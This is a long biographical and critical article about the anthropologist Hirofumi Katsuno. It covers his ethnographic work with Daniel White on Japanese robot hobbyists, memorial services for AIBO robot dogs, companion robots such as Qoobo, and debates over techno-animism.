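# Hirofumi Katsuno, anthropologist of robots and AI in Japan

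## Who is Hirofumi Katsuno, and how did he come to his post at Doshisha?

Hirofumi Katsuno (勝野宏史) is a cultural anthropologist and media scholar. He is a professor in the Department of Media, Journalism and Communications at Doshisha University, a private university in Kyoto. He studies how people in Japan build, sell, use and mourn robots, and what engineers there mean when they talk about giving a machine a heart. Since 2019 he has published most of his research on robots with the anthropologist Daniel White.

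Katsuno is an ethnographer. He spends time with people, observes and interviews them, and writes up what they do and say. Ethnographers also pay attention to their own reactions. In *Is Robot Empathy a Trap?* (2018), a SAPIENS podcast episode featuring Katsuno and White, White described lifting Pepper, a humanoid robot from the Japanese company SoftBank, out of its box. The robot was switched off and slumped over, and White, who has no children, felt something close to a parent's concern. One of the hosts, Jen Shannon, had met Pepper in a hotel lobby in Japan, watched it dance, heard its joints clack, and just found it weird. Two anecdotes can't show how people in general respond to Pepper, but they give a researcher things to ask about, such as the robot's posture, its noise, and whether a person meets it alone or in a queue at reception.

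### Education and appointments

Katsuno studied German before anthropology. *KATSUNO Hirofumi*, his entry in Doshisha University's researcher database as of July 2025, lists him in the German department of Dokkyo University, in Japan, from April 1993 to March 1997. After earning a BA there, he went to the University of Arizona in August 1997 and earned a second BA, in anthropology. In August 1999 he moved to the University of Hawai'i at Mānoa, where he earned an MA and, in May 2010, a PhD, both in anthropology. His doctoral thesis was on humanity, masculinity and the nation in Japanese robot culture. Between 2001 and 2003 he also took a graduate certificate programme in international cultural studies that the university ran with the East-West Center, a research and education institute in Honolulu.

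While writing his thesis, Katsuno also taught a course at Mānoa on Japanese culture and behaviour. He was publishing on Japanese internet users by 2002 and lecturing on the Hawaiian fans of a Japanese television superhero by 2003. From 2005 to 2010, he had outside funding to study how Japan's robot culture took shape.

He became an assistant professor at Doshisha in April 2010, at the start of the Japanese academic year and a month before the date of his doctorate. In April 2014 he moved to the Faculty of Human Sciences at Osaka University of Economics as an associate professor, and in April 2016 he returned to Doshisha at the same rank. He has been a full professor since April 2024.

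Internet Policy Review's *Hirofumi Katsuno*, a short biography on the website of a journal that has published him, still lists him as an associate professor. NII's *Katsuno Hirofumi*, an entry in the research-grant database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, lists him as a professor at Doshisha in 2026. It dates the title from 2023, earlier than the university does, but the university's date is safer because Doshisha is his employer.

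Grant records give some idea of what Katsuno worked on between his thesis and his work with White. NII lists two national grants with him as principal investigator. The first, from 2014 to 2016, funded a study of the plastic model kits of the 1960s and 1970s and the visions of a technological future that went with them. It began as he moved to Osaka and was still running when he returned to Doshisha. The second, from 2021 to 2024, funded a comparison of how Japan and the United Kingdom develop and introduce AI said to recognise emotions. Between 2013 and 2015 he also gave a series of conference talks on "ruinophilia", the taste for exploring modern ruins in post-industrial Japan. He studied robots before he turned to model kits and ruins, and work on robots is still the largest part of his output. The three topics are related, since the model kits and ruins also concern technological futures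 that people in Japan once imagined.

He has held two visiting posts in Europe. From August 2017 to September 2018 he was an associate researcher in the Department of History and Cultural Studies at the Free University of Berlin, on a project about emotional machines and intimacy in Japan. The university's project page, *EMTECH*, describes a five-year study led by Elena Giannoulis and funded by the European Research Council. It aimed to examine Japanese stories about people and machines, observe people with robots in homes and public places, and find out how humans form emotional bonds with machines. The page's team list does not include Katsuno, so his role and dates come from Doshisha's record. The list may show a later team, since it also omits White, whom SAPIENS placed in the same department in August 2018.

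From April 2021 to March 2022, Katsuno held his second visiting post, at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a University of Cambridge centre that studies AI and its consequences. By then White was also at Cambridge, in the Department of Social Anthropology. Katsuno kept his Doshisha post during both visiting appointments. He cannot have been in Germany for all of the Berlin one, because he spoke at conferences in Kyoto and Tokyo in May and June 2018.

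### An anthropologist in a media department

Robot dogs are an unusual subject for a media department, where teaching usually covers newspapers, broadcasting, advertising and the internet. Katsuno's biography at Internet Policy Review makes the connection clearer. It gives his main interest as the social and cultural impact of new media technologies, and in particular how "imagination, agency, and presence" form in settings where technology mediates what people experience. Agency here is the impression that a thing acts for reasons of its own, and presence is the impression that somebody is there. Media scholars have long studied how television announcers, chatroom users and video-game characters can produce a sense of presence through a screen, and the same question applies to robots, which have physical bodies.

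Katsuno's account of the robot Pepper on the SAPIENS podcast is a small example of the approach. Asked how the designers draw emotion out of people, he pointed to the system Pepper uses to follow a person's face, especially the eyes. This makes people feel that the machine is observing them on purpose, and some even feel that it cares about them. Katsuno explains the human response through a design feature, without making any claim about what goes on inside Pepper. Similarly, when the host asked whether robots can love, he answered that humans are coming to feel as if they do.

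His teaching is more conventional than his research on robots and AI. At Doshisha he has taught comparative media, communication theory, international communication, a practical course in media studies, and information behaviour, the study of how people look for and use information. At Osaka he taught an introduction to media studies and a course on social media.

He also spends a fair amount of time among engineers. According to Doshisha University, he gave a keynote at the Robotics Society of Japan's annual conference in 2020, joined the society's group on law and ethics the same year, and has sat on its editorial board since April 2025. He is a co-investigator on publicly funded projects about legal responsibility for robots and the ethics of living with them. This work gives him access to the people who make the machines, but it also makes him a colleague of some of the people whose claims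 he has to assess as an anthropologist.

### Affect, companion robots and kokoro

The term that appears most often in Katsuno's later work is "affect", which he and White use to mean bodily feeling before anyone has named it as a particular emotion. *Affect*, an encyclopedia entry by White and De Antoni (2025), gives everyday examples, such as the uneasy tingling of the skin in an unfamiliar forest or the sigh of relief at a home-cooked dish after months away. A person may later call these feelings fear or nostalgia, or may never name them. In this vocabulary, a feeling becomes an emotion once it has a name that other people share.

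Scholars disagree about how far apart affect and emotion are. The philosopher Brian Massumi treats affect as an intensity that moves through and between bodies before people are conscious of it, and emotion as what remains once it has been put into words. Critics such as Sara Ahmed and Ruth Leys object that this treats affect as a natural force, separate from history, politics and belief. Katsuno's definition is closer to the critics' view. In *Haptic Creatures*, a book chapter on robots and touch, Katsuno and White (2022) define affect as "socially conditioned bodily senses". On that view, a shiver or a pang of tenderness is physical but also partly shaped by upbringing and surroundings.

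The concept is hard to study ethnographically because much of the evidence is what people say, and anyone who describes a feeling in an interview has already put it into words. Observation helps, since a researcher can see someone reach out to stroke a robot before they have said what they think of it. But the researcher still has to interpret what the gesture says about the person's feelings. Katsuno and White admit that the appeal of touching these robots is also hard to convey in text, and they add photographs to compensate.

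The robots at issue are companion robots, which are sold mainly to keep people company rather than to do a task. They belong to social robotics, the branch of robotics that builds machines to communicate with people and help them in daily life. Japanese makers have used several labels, including "entertainment robot", "communication robot" and "personal robot", and Katsuno and White propose "companion robot" as the category into which these are merging. The best-known example is Sony's robot dog AIBO, which went on sale in 1999 for about 2,500 US dollars. White explains in Anthropology News that the name combines "AI" with "robot" and puns on *aibō*, a Japanese word for partner or pal. Sony dropped the line in 2006 and brought it back in 2018 as "aibo", in lower case. Other companion robots include Pepper and Fujisoft's Palro, a conversation partner for the elderly.

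Engineers in Japan often describe the aim of such work as a robot with *kokoro*, a word that covers heart, mind and feeling together. English speakers tend to put thinking in the head and feeling in the heart. White and Katsuno (2022) argue in *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* that when writing on artificial intelligence began to reach Japan in the 1960s, the Japanese words for mind and intelligence already referred to the heart as much as to the brain. Putting intelligence into a machine therefore involved emotion from early on. Because people understood emotion as bodily, intelligence seemed to need a body too, which helps to explain the Japanese attachment to humanoid robots.

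Vocabulary is weak evidence for what engineers build, though. According to the same essay, Pepper, Palro and AIBO all draw on the theory of the American psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that six basic emotions are recognisable in faces everywhere. A company can therefore advertise a machine as having *kokoro* while using an American model of emotion. Sometimes the word is little more than a label for a mechanism. Poochi, a toy dog that Sega Toys released in 2000, had a "heart circuit" (*kokoro kairo*), a program that cycled between good and bad moods and changed its rhythm according to how often the owner petted or spoke to the toy.

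### The animism explanation

A common claim about robots in Japan is that the Japanese accept them because of animism, the belief that things such as rocks, tools or machines have a spirit. The argument is usually based on religion. Shinto, Japan's indigenous tradition, recognises spirits in natural objects and some man-made ones, and Buddhism is supposed to draw no hard line between people and the rest of the world. According to this argument, someone raised with these ideas will readily grant a robot a kind of life, while a European or American sees a rival or a monster. Scholars use the term techno-animism for the idea that people, often the Japanese in particular, extend animism to technology.

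MIT Media Lab's *why westerners fear robots and the japanese do not* gives the popular version. It quotes Osamu Tezuka, the cartoonist who created Astro Boy, as saying that the Japanese "accept robots easily along with the wide world about us", including insects and rocks. Kitano's *‘Rinri’* gives an academic version, which traces Japan's favourable view of robots to animism and to a Japanese form of ethics, *rinri*, and argues that both have benefited the country's robotics.

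This explanation conflates a claim about attitudes with a claim about their cause. To show that the Japanese are readier to accept robots, researchers would have to compare how people in different countries respond to the same machines. They would need further evidence to show that animism is the reason, because comics, marketing and government money could produce the same result. Tezuka's remark can't establish either claim because it is one man's opinion, and he had spent much of his career drawing a lovable robot.

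Jennifer Robertson, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan who has written a book on Japanese robots, offered a more political explanation on the SAPIENS podcast. In the 1920s and 1930s, she said, stories everywhere had both murderous robots and helpful ones. Japan is different now because its population is ageing and shrinking fast, and its conservative politicians would rather fill the gap with machines than with foreign workers. If she is right, much of the official enthusiasm for robots has little to do with belief in spirits. Katsuno and White make the same point about government policy and cite her for it.

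Scholars in Japan have also questioned techno-animism. Kureha (呉羽, 2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), accepts that a technology's effects depend on the culture around it but criticises techno-animism as an account of Japan. Sakura (2023), in *Theoretical and comparative studies of the concept of "techno-animism"*, reports on a four-year University of Tokyo project that began sympathetic to the idea, on the view that treating machines as lifelike beings rather than enemies could help people live with them. He found techno-animist elements in some Japanese robotics research but concluded that more study is needed to establish whether they are peculiar to Japan. His caution carries some weight because the project had hoped to put the idea to use.

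People in Japanese robotics do sometimes talk about spirits. The practitioners Gray (2026) spoke to for a thesis often brought up Shinto, Buddhist compassion and the friendly robots of popular culture to explain why they were open to artificial beings. Gray treats such talk as vocabularies that particular communities use to understand and justify their work, not as proof of a single Japanese worldview.

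Katsuno's statements have shifted a little. On the SAPIENS podcast in 2018, he said he did not want to generalise about the Japanese, but he still did so somewhat. He spoke of an "uncritical celebration of the robots" in Japan, and supposed that a machine's gaze, which might make Americans anxious, could feel protective there. He said he and White still wanted to investigate this. Four years later, White and Katsuno were more cautious. They observed that Japanese roboticists often like the idea of a special Japanese bond with robots as much as the foreign scholars who write about them do, and they set out to give a less caricatured picture.

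Katsuno and White used the term "animacy" in the title of their 2021 article on a memorial service for robot pets. It means the quality of seeming alive, whatever one believes about spirits. The distinction matters for the fieldwork because an ethnographer can watch a woman respond to her AIBO's animacy, as when she strokes it because it seems pleased to see her, but would have to ask her whether she thinks it has a spirit.

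## What did he learn from fans and amateur robot builders?

Before he wrote about robots, Katsuno studied people's attachments to typed faces, cartoon monsters and a television hero. The earliest article that Doshisha University lists for him, written with the University of Hawai'i anthropologist Christine Yano, is from 2002 and is about the sense of self among Japanese internet users. A chapter from 2007 is about *kaomoji* in a chatroom for housewives. Japanese users make these little faces out of punctuation marks to stand in for expressions that others in the chatroom can't see.

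He also compared the Japanese and English versions of the Pokémon television series, first for a conference in Honolulu in 2000 and then in a 2004 chapter on its adaptation for the American market. Two more chapters, from 2006 and 2010, are about Hawai'i fans of *Kikaida*, a Japanese live-action series from the 1970s whose hero is an android. Katsuno linked the show's revival in Hawai'i decades later to local nostalgia and to a generation's identity, which companies could package and sell.

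These studies all concern how people come to feel close to something artificial, and how it becomes part of their identity. In the title of a grant he held in 2004 and 2005, Katsuno asked more directly whether "living through characters" in Japanese consumer culture was fetishism, meaning roughly that people credit a product with powers it does not have, or a way of forming an identity. This attachment is harder to explain in robot builders than in television fans, because builders install the motors themselves and know exactly why the robot moves.

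### The Robo-One contest

Katsuno found the robot builders he studied at Robo-One, a tournament in which two-legged robots fight each other. TJF, a Japanese foundation for cultural exchange, dates the first contest to 2001 in its chronology of Japanese robots. By 2006 more than 200 teams had taken part, according to Nipponia (2006), a magazine about Japan for foreign readers. The editor of a Japanese robot-contest magazine told Nipponia that the country held perhaps 150 to 200 robot competitions a year, counting preliminary rounds. The Robo-One Committee's *Announcement* (2025) announced the 44th tournament for September 2025, with a separate competition for beginners.

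He probably did the fieldwork in the middle and late 2000s, when he had funding for it, and he was giving conference talks on robot builders by 2007. He used the research in his doctoral thesis, *Materializing Dreams* (2010), and then in two articles on the builders, "The Robot's Heart" (2011) and "Robot Dreams" (2013).

Lem Fugitt, who has written about Japanese hobby robots for years, told Make (2013) that nobody competed in robot contests full time and that many entrants had engineering jobs, designing things like wind generators or large valves. One owned a small ramen truck and had automated its interior, including the dishwashing. Because Japan is compact, competitors could easily get to a contest or practice session two or three times a month.

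### Control and escape

According to a short summary by someone who heard Katsuno speak in Boston in 2007, he said that robot building attracts many Japanese men because it gives them some control. They have to fit into a strict hierarchy at work, but as hobbyists they decide what their robots look like and do. This account is second-hand, and it gives the talk a title that Doshisha lists for a paper in Oslo the same year, so Katsuno's published work is the better guide where the two overlap.

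"Robot Dreams", which Katsuno reprinted in 2017 in the collection *Escaping Japan*, is more about escape. Kwon, reviewing the collection, describes the hobby as relief from the deprivation and anxiety that the men feel under corporate constraints. The escape is also nostalgic. By playing with technology, the men re-establish a masculine identity and pursue *otoko no roman*, or "male-romanticism", the sort of dream or adventure that a man is supposed to have in him. Centeno Martin (2018), in *Interrogating Forms of Dissidence*, places this escape between fantasy and reality. Katsuno later took up a similar theme in his research on plastic model kits, which he framed as a study of how a boys' culture formed during Japan's years of rapid growth.

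One of the people Fugitt described designs valves all day. He already gets to build things, so on Katsuno's account he must lack a say over what he builds and how. That is plausible, but an engineer may also build robots at the weekend simply because he likes engineering. Fugitt also described the owner of a ramen truck, who presumably has no corporate superior to get away from. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to compare builders who have a lot of freedom at work with those who have very little. If the second group were no keener on the hobby, the argument about control would look weak.

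The hobby has its own pressures. Newser's *Robots Battle for Championship*, a summary of a Reuters report, quotes the designer of a former champion robot as saying that nobody could win without a major innovation every six months. Centeno Martin makes the related point that people throughout *Escaping Japan* never entirely leave their social constraints behind.

### Why human-shaped robots, and why "children"?

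Katsuno's Boston listener also reported that human-shaped robots were far more popular among the builders than any other kind. Katsuno suggested that a human shape might increase the builder's sense of dominance over someone else. The builders tended to say that such robots were more interesting and often more challenging, and that they could relate the robots' movements to their own. One man was trying to reproduce the exact movements of karate and dreamed of building a robot that was the perfect martial arts master.

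The builders' explanation seems stronger to me than the one about dominance, because it says something about how the work gets done.

A builder who wants a robot to throw a punch can stand up, throw one, and notice where the weight goes. However, the sample is skewed toward people who like human-shaped machines, because Robo-One is a contest for two-legged robots and its committee exists partly to promote them. In Japan's robot sumo tournament, which Nipponia also describes, a robot wins by pushing its opponent out of the ring and doesn't need legs. Research among people who build sumo robots might have found quite different tastes.

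The same listener noted that builders often called their robots their children. A parent makes a child, looks after it, worries about it and has authority over it, so the word could express a wish for control as well as tenderness. It may also be a habit of speech that builders pick up from one another, as people call boats "she" without meaning much by it. The word is stronger evidence of how a builder feels if his behaviour matches it, for instance if he keeps an old robot that can no longer win.

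### Tinkering and the robot's heart

Katsuno's fullest account of people's attachment to robots is in *The Robot's Heart* (2011), an ethnographic study of Robo-One participants. He argues that the stories of intimacy people usually tell about each other reappear in their dealings with humanoid robots. The builders and their audience understand this intimacy in terms of *kokoro* (heart). In Katsuno's view, the robot's heart emerges in a "grey area between technological material and human imagination".

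People reach it by tinkering and by watching. Katsuno and White later used his idea of tinkering to describe how companies develop commercial robots. They called tinkering bottom-up, experimental, concrete, centred on the object and potentially endless, in contrast to robotics in academic institutions, which they described as top-down, linear and driven by theory. In this picture, a university researcher builds a machine to test a model of walking or emotion, while a tinkerer starts with a machine that keeps falling over, changes something and looks again.

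Suppose a builder slows one joint to stop his robot toppling, and the robot now seems to hesitate before it strikes. The pause looks like caution, so he keeps it and adjusts the next movement to match. Someone in the audience sees a cautious fighter. Katsuno calls this kind of back-and-forth an endless hermeneutic circle, a term from the theory of interpretation for how a reader's understanding of the parts changes their understanding of the whole, and vice versa. In his account, it also changes the people involved, who come away with a different sense of their own *kokoro*.

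This claim is more interesting than the one about control, and the two are hard to reconcile. If a machine does exactly what its owner wants, he has little room to discover a heart in it. The hesitation in the example matters because the builder did not plan it. Perhaps the men want control over the project and surprises from the robot, which is roughly what many people want from a hobby. The claim that builders' sense of their own hearts changes is much harder to check, because we would need to know how they thought about themselves before they took up robots.

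Tinkering and institutional robotics also overlap somewhat at Robo-One. Many of the tinkerers are professional engineers, who can carry methods between their jobs and their hobby. The contest has a committee and rules, and in 2025 it had a corporate sponsor.

### From a hobby to an image of the nation

Corporate robots formed much of the background to the hobby. Sony's first 3,000 AIBOs sold out in 20 minutes in 1999, according to TJF, and Honda announced its walking humanoid ASIMO the following year. Toyota showed its "partner robots" at the Aichi Expo in 2005. But as companies gave up consumer robot projects because of the cost, the chairman of the Robo-One committee told Reuters that the future of robotics depended on amateurs. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his claim shows how an organiser could present a weekend contest as important to industry.

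An article in Nipponia, a magazine that appeared on a website sponsored by Japan's foreign ministry, described combat robot sports to foreign readers as "a big hit in Japan". The men who built the robots may have been thinking about technical details such as knee joints. But coverage like this gave their contest national importance by making it part of a picture of Japan as a country that loves robots, alongside AIBO and ASIMO.

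The nation was a theme of Katsuno's work from early on. It appears in the subtitle of his thesis, and Doshisha lists his 2007 Boston talk as "Nationalizing Technology". He returned to it in "Branding Humanoid Japan", a chapter in *Assembling Japan*, the collection edited by Kirsch, Martinez and White (2016). (This is Merry White of Boston University, not Daniel White.) Merry White's chapter, on coffee, is a helpful comparison. Coffee beans are imported, but Japanese equipment and technique have spread around the world, and the "Japaneseness" of the result has become a brand. The robot was an import too. Shibe and Tebble, in their review of *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, date the Japanese word *robotto* to the mid-1920s. A national brand like this depends on what people do with a thing and how they advertise it, and doesn't require an ancient affinity for it.

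### Robertson on gender and nation

Jennifer Robertson's *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* covers much of the same ground but focuses on government and professional robotics. According to Leonardo's *Review of Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, one of her main examples is Innovation 25, a government programme under prime minister Shinzo Abe. It came with a manga about the Innobes, a family that includes a robot. Robertson argues that such projects use new machines to bring back an old ideal of the household, with women at home and the family as the basic unit of the nation. She calls this "reactionary postmodernism". She also connects it to exclusion, pointing out that a robot seal called Paro has an entry in Japan's family registration system while many ethnic Koreans who live in Japan lack citizenship.

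Jennifer Robertson's argument about gender begins with robot design. In an interview with Daniel White for the blog CaMP Anthropology, she said that most roboticists are men who take for granted that women belong in the home and men in public life, and that they build robots to match. In *Tomoko Tamari Interviews Jennifer Robertson on Robo Sexism in Japan*, she discusses a female android whose face the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro based on the average face of young Japanese women. Robertson interprets the result as a map of national ethnic identity.

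Viewers also help decide a robot's gender. In *An Oscar for Wakamaru*, Robertson says that almost all her students in Michigan see the humanoid Wakamaru as female when she shows them a picture of it, because its body flares out like a petticoat. Her remark to White was also about roboticists across countries and cultures. If men everywhere build their assumptions about gender into robots, that part of her argument isn't specific to Japan. The family policy and the android's face are better evidence for a link to the nation.

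Robertson and Katsuno both find men using futuristic machines to recover something old, but they study different people. The government plans and laboratory robots that Robertson studies show what powerful people want the future to be, but not whether anyone else wants it. Katsuno's amateur builders are looking for a break from the corporate order that Robertson's planners want to preserve. The break is temporary, because the men return to their jobs, and according to Kwon they use it to recover a masculine identity. If the hobby makes office life bearable, it may help to preserve it, in which case Katsuno's evidence would support Robertson's argument.

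### What hobbyists can show about Japan

Interviews with builders are good evidence of how builders talk, what they enjoy and how an attachment to a machine can develop, but not of what Japanese people in general think about robots. Two hundred teams is a tiny number in a country of well over 100 million people, and builders are the people most likely to be fond of robots. The builders in Katsuno's account are also mostly men, so we can learn little from it about how women see the same machines.

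Sabanovic (2014) notes that cross-cultural research has challenged the assumption that the Japanese public is uniquely accepting of robots. She also cites critical studies that find the government and others have worked continually to present robots as native to Japanese culture. Generalizing about Japan from a Robo-One final would repeat that promotional image.

The intimacy that Katsuno found may come partly from how long builders spend with their robots. Fugitt told Make that robot teams in the United States, especially school teams, often stay together for a year and then hand over to new builders, whereas people in Robo-One carry on. Someone who has worked on robots for years and takes them to an event every other week has more chance to grow attached to them than a student who leaves after two semesters. A study of long-term hobbyists in America would help show how much of the attachment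 comes from time and how much from ideas about *kokoro*.

Culture could still matter in such a comparison. Shawn Bender, who has also written a book on robots in Japan, rejects sweeping claims about the Japanese and their machines. But in CaMP Anthropology's *Shawn Bender on his book, Feeling Machines* (2025), he said he would hesitate to play down how cultural understandings shape the way people in particular places design technologies and give them meaning. An American hobbyist might become just as fond of a robot after ten years but never think to describe the feeling as a meeting with its heart.

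## What did Katsuno and Daniel White find about robots made for companionship?

Katsuno and White found that people can treat a robot as alive, and take comfort from it, without deciding whether it really is. Their main evidence comes from fieldwork in which White attended a Buddhist memorial service for robot dogs in April 2018 and Katsuno gave students a headless robot cat to try in June 2019. They also asked how companies make money from this attachment.

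### How the partnership began

White studied emotion in government before he studied it in machines. He earned a PhD in anthropology at Rice University in Texas in 2011 and taught at Hosei University in Tokyo from 2012 to 2017, according to *Daniel White*, a CV from his time at Freie Universität Berlin. His book *Administering Affect* links campaigns such as "Cool Japan", which promote the country through its pop culture, to anxiety among the Japanese public, according to *The Automaton of Affect in Japanese Robotics* (2023), Simon Fraser University's announcement of a lecture by him.

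White and Katsuno had probably met long before Berlin. White earned a master's degree in Japanese literature at the University of Hawai'i in 2006, when Katsuno was a doctoral student there. Both gave papers on escape at an anthropology conference in New Orleans in 2010 and wrote chapters for the collection *Escaping Japan*.

Katsuno and White began working together on robots around "Emotional Machines", Elena Giannoulis's Berlin project on intimacy and technology in Japan. The European Research Council funded the project through a Starting Grant, according to the European Commission's CORDIS database. Doshisha University lists Katsuno as a co-investigator on the grant from August 2017 to September 2018. White presented the project with Giannoulis in Potsdam and Berlin, and in June 2018 he and Katsuno gave a talk in Tokyo about people's first encounters with robots.

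According to CORDIS, the project's central hypothesis was that engineers were building a literary and artistic tradition particular to Japan into companion robots. White and Katsuno ended up giving less weight to tradition and more to the market.

Katsuno and White share both the fieldwork and the writing. White went to the memorial service and is first author of the article about it, while Katsuno ran the student workshop and is first author of the chapter about it. Both took part in the longer conversations with priests and robot users.

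On the SAPIENS podcast in August 2018, Katsuno talked about Pepper's gaze and White talked about the theory of emotion inside such machines. White said that engineers need something to measure, so they pick a simple theory, usually the one with six basic emotions. The machine can then collect only data that fit those six categories. White also said that emotional technology was in many ways reproducing older forms of intimacy that had "grown a little thin". He and Katsuno later made the stronger claim that some robots allow relationships that have no earlier model.

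### A memorial service for 109 robot dogs

When Sony dropped AIBO in 2006, it also stopped repairing it, which left owners with ageing robots they couldn't get fixed. Norimatsu Nobuyuki, a former Sony employee, set up a repair firm, A-FUN, whose staff call repairs "surgery" and the robots they strip for parts "organ donors". Some owners found it hard to part with a broken AIBO. Norimatsu asked Ōi Bungen, a Buddhist priest he had heard on local radio, to hold memorial services for the robots. Ōi began in 2015 and holds a service whenever he has about a hundred robots.

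White attended the sixth, at Ōi's temple in rural Chiba. In *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (2021), he and Katsuno describe 109 AIBOs on a three-tiered altar covered in white linen, facing about fifty people. Ōi chanted from the Lotus Sutra and walked along the row waving prayer beads, to free the robots' spirits from their bodies. Palro, the conversation robot, recited the closing sutra, assisted by two dog-like robots. A-FUN's staff then boxed the AIBOs and sent them to the service centre for parts.

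A-FUN employees outnumbered owners among the fifty people in the room. The service also helps the firm get the parts it needs from robots that owners are reluctant to give up. Norimatsu and Ōi both firmly deny that money is the motive, and donations to the temple are normal at any Buddhist service. An owner's grief can be real even if the ceremony is useful to a business. But the study shows much more about the two men who designed the ceremony than about the people who brought their robots to it.

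Much of the article is about Ōi. He reads Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and jokes that stories from Buddhist priests are among the three most boring things in life. For the second service he wrote his own prayer, which moves from the industrial revolution through cybernetics to the claim that "there is no difference between inanimate and animate objects". The prayer ends by addressing AIBO and the spirit "seemingly" within the machine. White and Katsuno chose "seemingly" to translate a Japanese phrase that leaves open whether the spirit is there.

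### Seimeikan, and a death that Sony left out

Engineers use the word *seimeikan*, or "sense of life", for what they want people to feel around a robot. Realistic movement is part of it, but Sony's engineers also wanted AIBO to be surprising and fun. They rewrote two of the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself. AIBO still had to avoid harming anyone, but it was to love its owners instead of obeying them. It had to put up with their chatter, but could sometimes say nasty things back. A robot dog seems more alive if it occasionally refuses to do as it is told.

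The engineers also programmed AIBO to develop through four stages, which a diagram in the article labels childhood, youth, adolescence and adulthood. How it developed depended on how people treated it, so each owner ended up with a somewhat different robot. The engineers considered adding death but decided it would be a bad idea for an entertainment robot. According to White and Katsuno, owners added death themselves as a fifth stage when the robots' bodies broke down.

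Owners, a repairman and a priest together made it possible for an AIBO to "die". An AIBO beyond repair could have stayed on a shelf indefinitely, but it "died" when someone agreed to let A-FUN take it apart. The ceremony gave that decision a meaning the owner could accept.

White and Katsuno use the case to argue that animacy, the quality of seeming alive, depends on a capacity that people can learn and exercise. They contrast this with two familiar explanations, which credit either a special Japanese receptiveness to spirits or engineers' skill in copying universal features of life. In their view, companies design robots to evoke a sense of life, owners get better at feeling it, and the companies learn from the owners.

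Their best evidence is Ōi's account of his training as a Buddhist priest. His teachers had told him that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees all have the Buddha-nature, but he says he did not understand what this meant until he felt it with Sony's AIBO. This suggests that growing up with the tradition is not enough to produce the feeling. Matsunaga, a technology consultant who was quick to adopt companion robots, relied even less on tradition. He thinks his possessions have spirit "because I want to think so", and the feeling produces a story that moves him.

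Even if people learn to treat a robot as alive, culture may still help. Memorial services for worn-out sewing needles go back at least to the Edo period, which began in 1603, and someone who knows of them may find it easier to mourn a robot. In his prayer, Ōi calls the feeling a "sensibility particular to Japanese." White and Katsuno reply that people enjoy giving animacy a national character, and that this enjoyment doesn't prove a shared belief. That seems right, but it leaves open how much a Japanese upbringing helps. Ōi's story of how he learned is also a memory, which is weaker evidence than watching someone learn. A researcher could follow first-time owners in several countries for a year and see who comes to treat the robot as alive.

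### Affect as method

The article also proposes what White and Katsuno call "affect as method", in which researchers treat their own bodily feelings as a source of evidence and let those feelings change how the fieldwork goes.

At first, when Ōi or another priest contradicted himself, the two anthropologists frowned, interrupted and tried to resolve the contradiction. The priests laughed. After many hours of conversation over about a year, White and Katsuno relaxed and began to enjoy the contradictions too. They concluded that they had mistaken "is AIBO alive?" for a puzzle the priests had failed to solve, when the priests were treating it more like a game.

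This is a real gain, because an interviewer who keeps demanding a yes or no will never find out that people are happy without one. The risk is that the researcher ends up simply agreeing with whoever is most enjoyable to talk to. White and Katsuno anticipate this and warn against reading too much through "the alluring trope of an enlightened monk on a hill", and Ōi is funny, learned and generous with his time. They defend giving him so much space by arguing that he best shows how feelings about animacy can change with technology. But because they chose him for how well he illustrates this idea, we can't learn from him how common it is. A few long interviews with owners who found the ceremony silly, or who sold their AIBO for parts without hesitation, would have been a good check.

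If the researchers' feelings are evidence, it matters who had them, but after the opening pages the article mostly uses "we", which makes this hard to tell. White had spent years studying Japan from outside, and Katsuno was educated partly in Japan. If both learned to laugh along in the same way, that would support the claim that the capacity is learned, but if only one did, it would be interesting to know which.

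White's later conference paper on the robot maker Groove X, *Love X Robot*, describes moments of "affective discordance" during fieldwork, when the anthropologist's feelings did not match those of the engineers. Such moments make the method more trustworthy, since a researcher who always reports being won over has no way of noticing a mistake.

White and Katsuno also worry that companies could turn people's care for robots against them by privately collecting information about their emotions. *The Future of LOVOT*, a 2019 blog post by White for CASTAC, describes Groove X's plans for LOVOT, a furry robot on wheels that seeks out affection. The company wanted to log who held the robot, for how long and in which clothes, so that a grown-up child could check on a parent who lived alone. Feeling is not much use as a research method here, because the parent would feel only the robot's warmth in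 their lap. A researcher would have to read the contract or ask the engineers to learn about the log.

### A cat without a head

In their other main study, Katsuno and White use the term "haptic creature" for a robot that comforts people through movement and touch. Their main example is Qoobo, a furry cushion with a tail, made by Yukai Engineering. Qoobo has no face and does not recognise emotions. Its sensors measure how hard and how fast someone strokes it, and the tail moves to match. The designers deliberately left the animal incomplete so that people would imagine the rest.

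In June 2019 Katsuno held a workshop on social robots at Doshisha with 20 participants, none of whom had seen Qoobo before. Some stroked it at once, while others looked puzzled. Three participants spent a week with the robot and then gave interviews. The chapter focuses on two of the workshop's students, Hikari and Kaori, both 21-year-old women.

Hikari had grown up with a cat and missed it, because her apartment did not allow pets. When she switched Qoobo on at home, she smiled and began tossing it from side to side, as she used to do with the cat. Within days the differences began to bother her. Qoobo did not get warm on her lap or come to her, and it was "too obedient", whereas a cat purrs and rebels. Yet when the tail happened to brush her arm, it reminded her of touching her cat and comforted her. This accidental comfort fits the AIBO engineers' view that a lifelike robot should not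 be entirely predictable.

Kaori had allergies and had never kept any pets but goldfish. Her mother saw Qoobo over Skype and called it creepy, but Kaori was delighted, especially when it left hair on her T-shirt like a real pet. She kept it for about three months. After about a week, she decided that it could not replace an animal, mainly because it never approached her. She never said "I'm home!" to it, but she still reached for it when she lost at the video game Splatoon. She preferred it to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, because a wrong answer from Siri reminded her that she was talking to a program, while Qoobo always responded in some way when she stroked it. She called this "robotic healing".

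Katsuno and White take Kaori's phrase as a sign that a new kind of intimacy is forming, one that people judge against other artificial characters as well as animals. Kaori did compare Qoobo with Siri and with Baymax, a robot from a Disney film, but she also repeatedly compared it with a pet and found it lacking. Her account may simply describe a pleasant object that helps a little when she is annoyed, as a stress ball does. The study did not compare Qoobo with an ordinary cushion or with a Qoobo whose motor was off, so it cannot show how much the tail adds.

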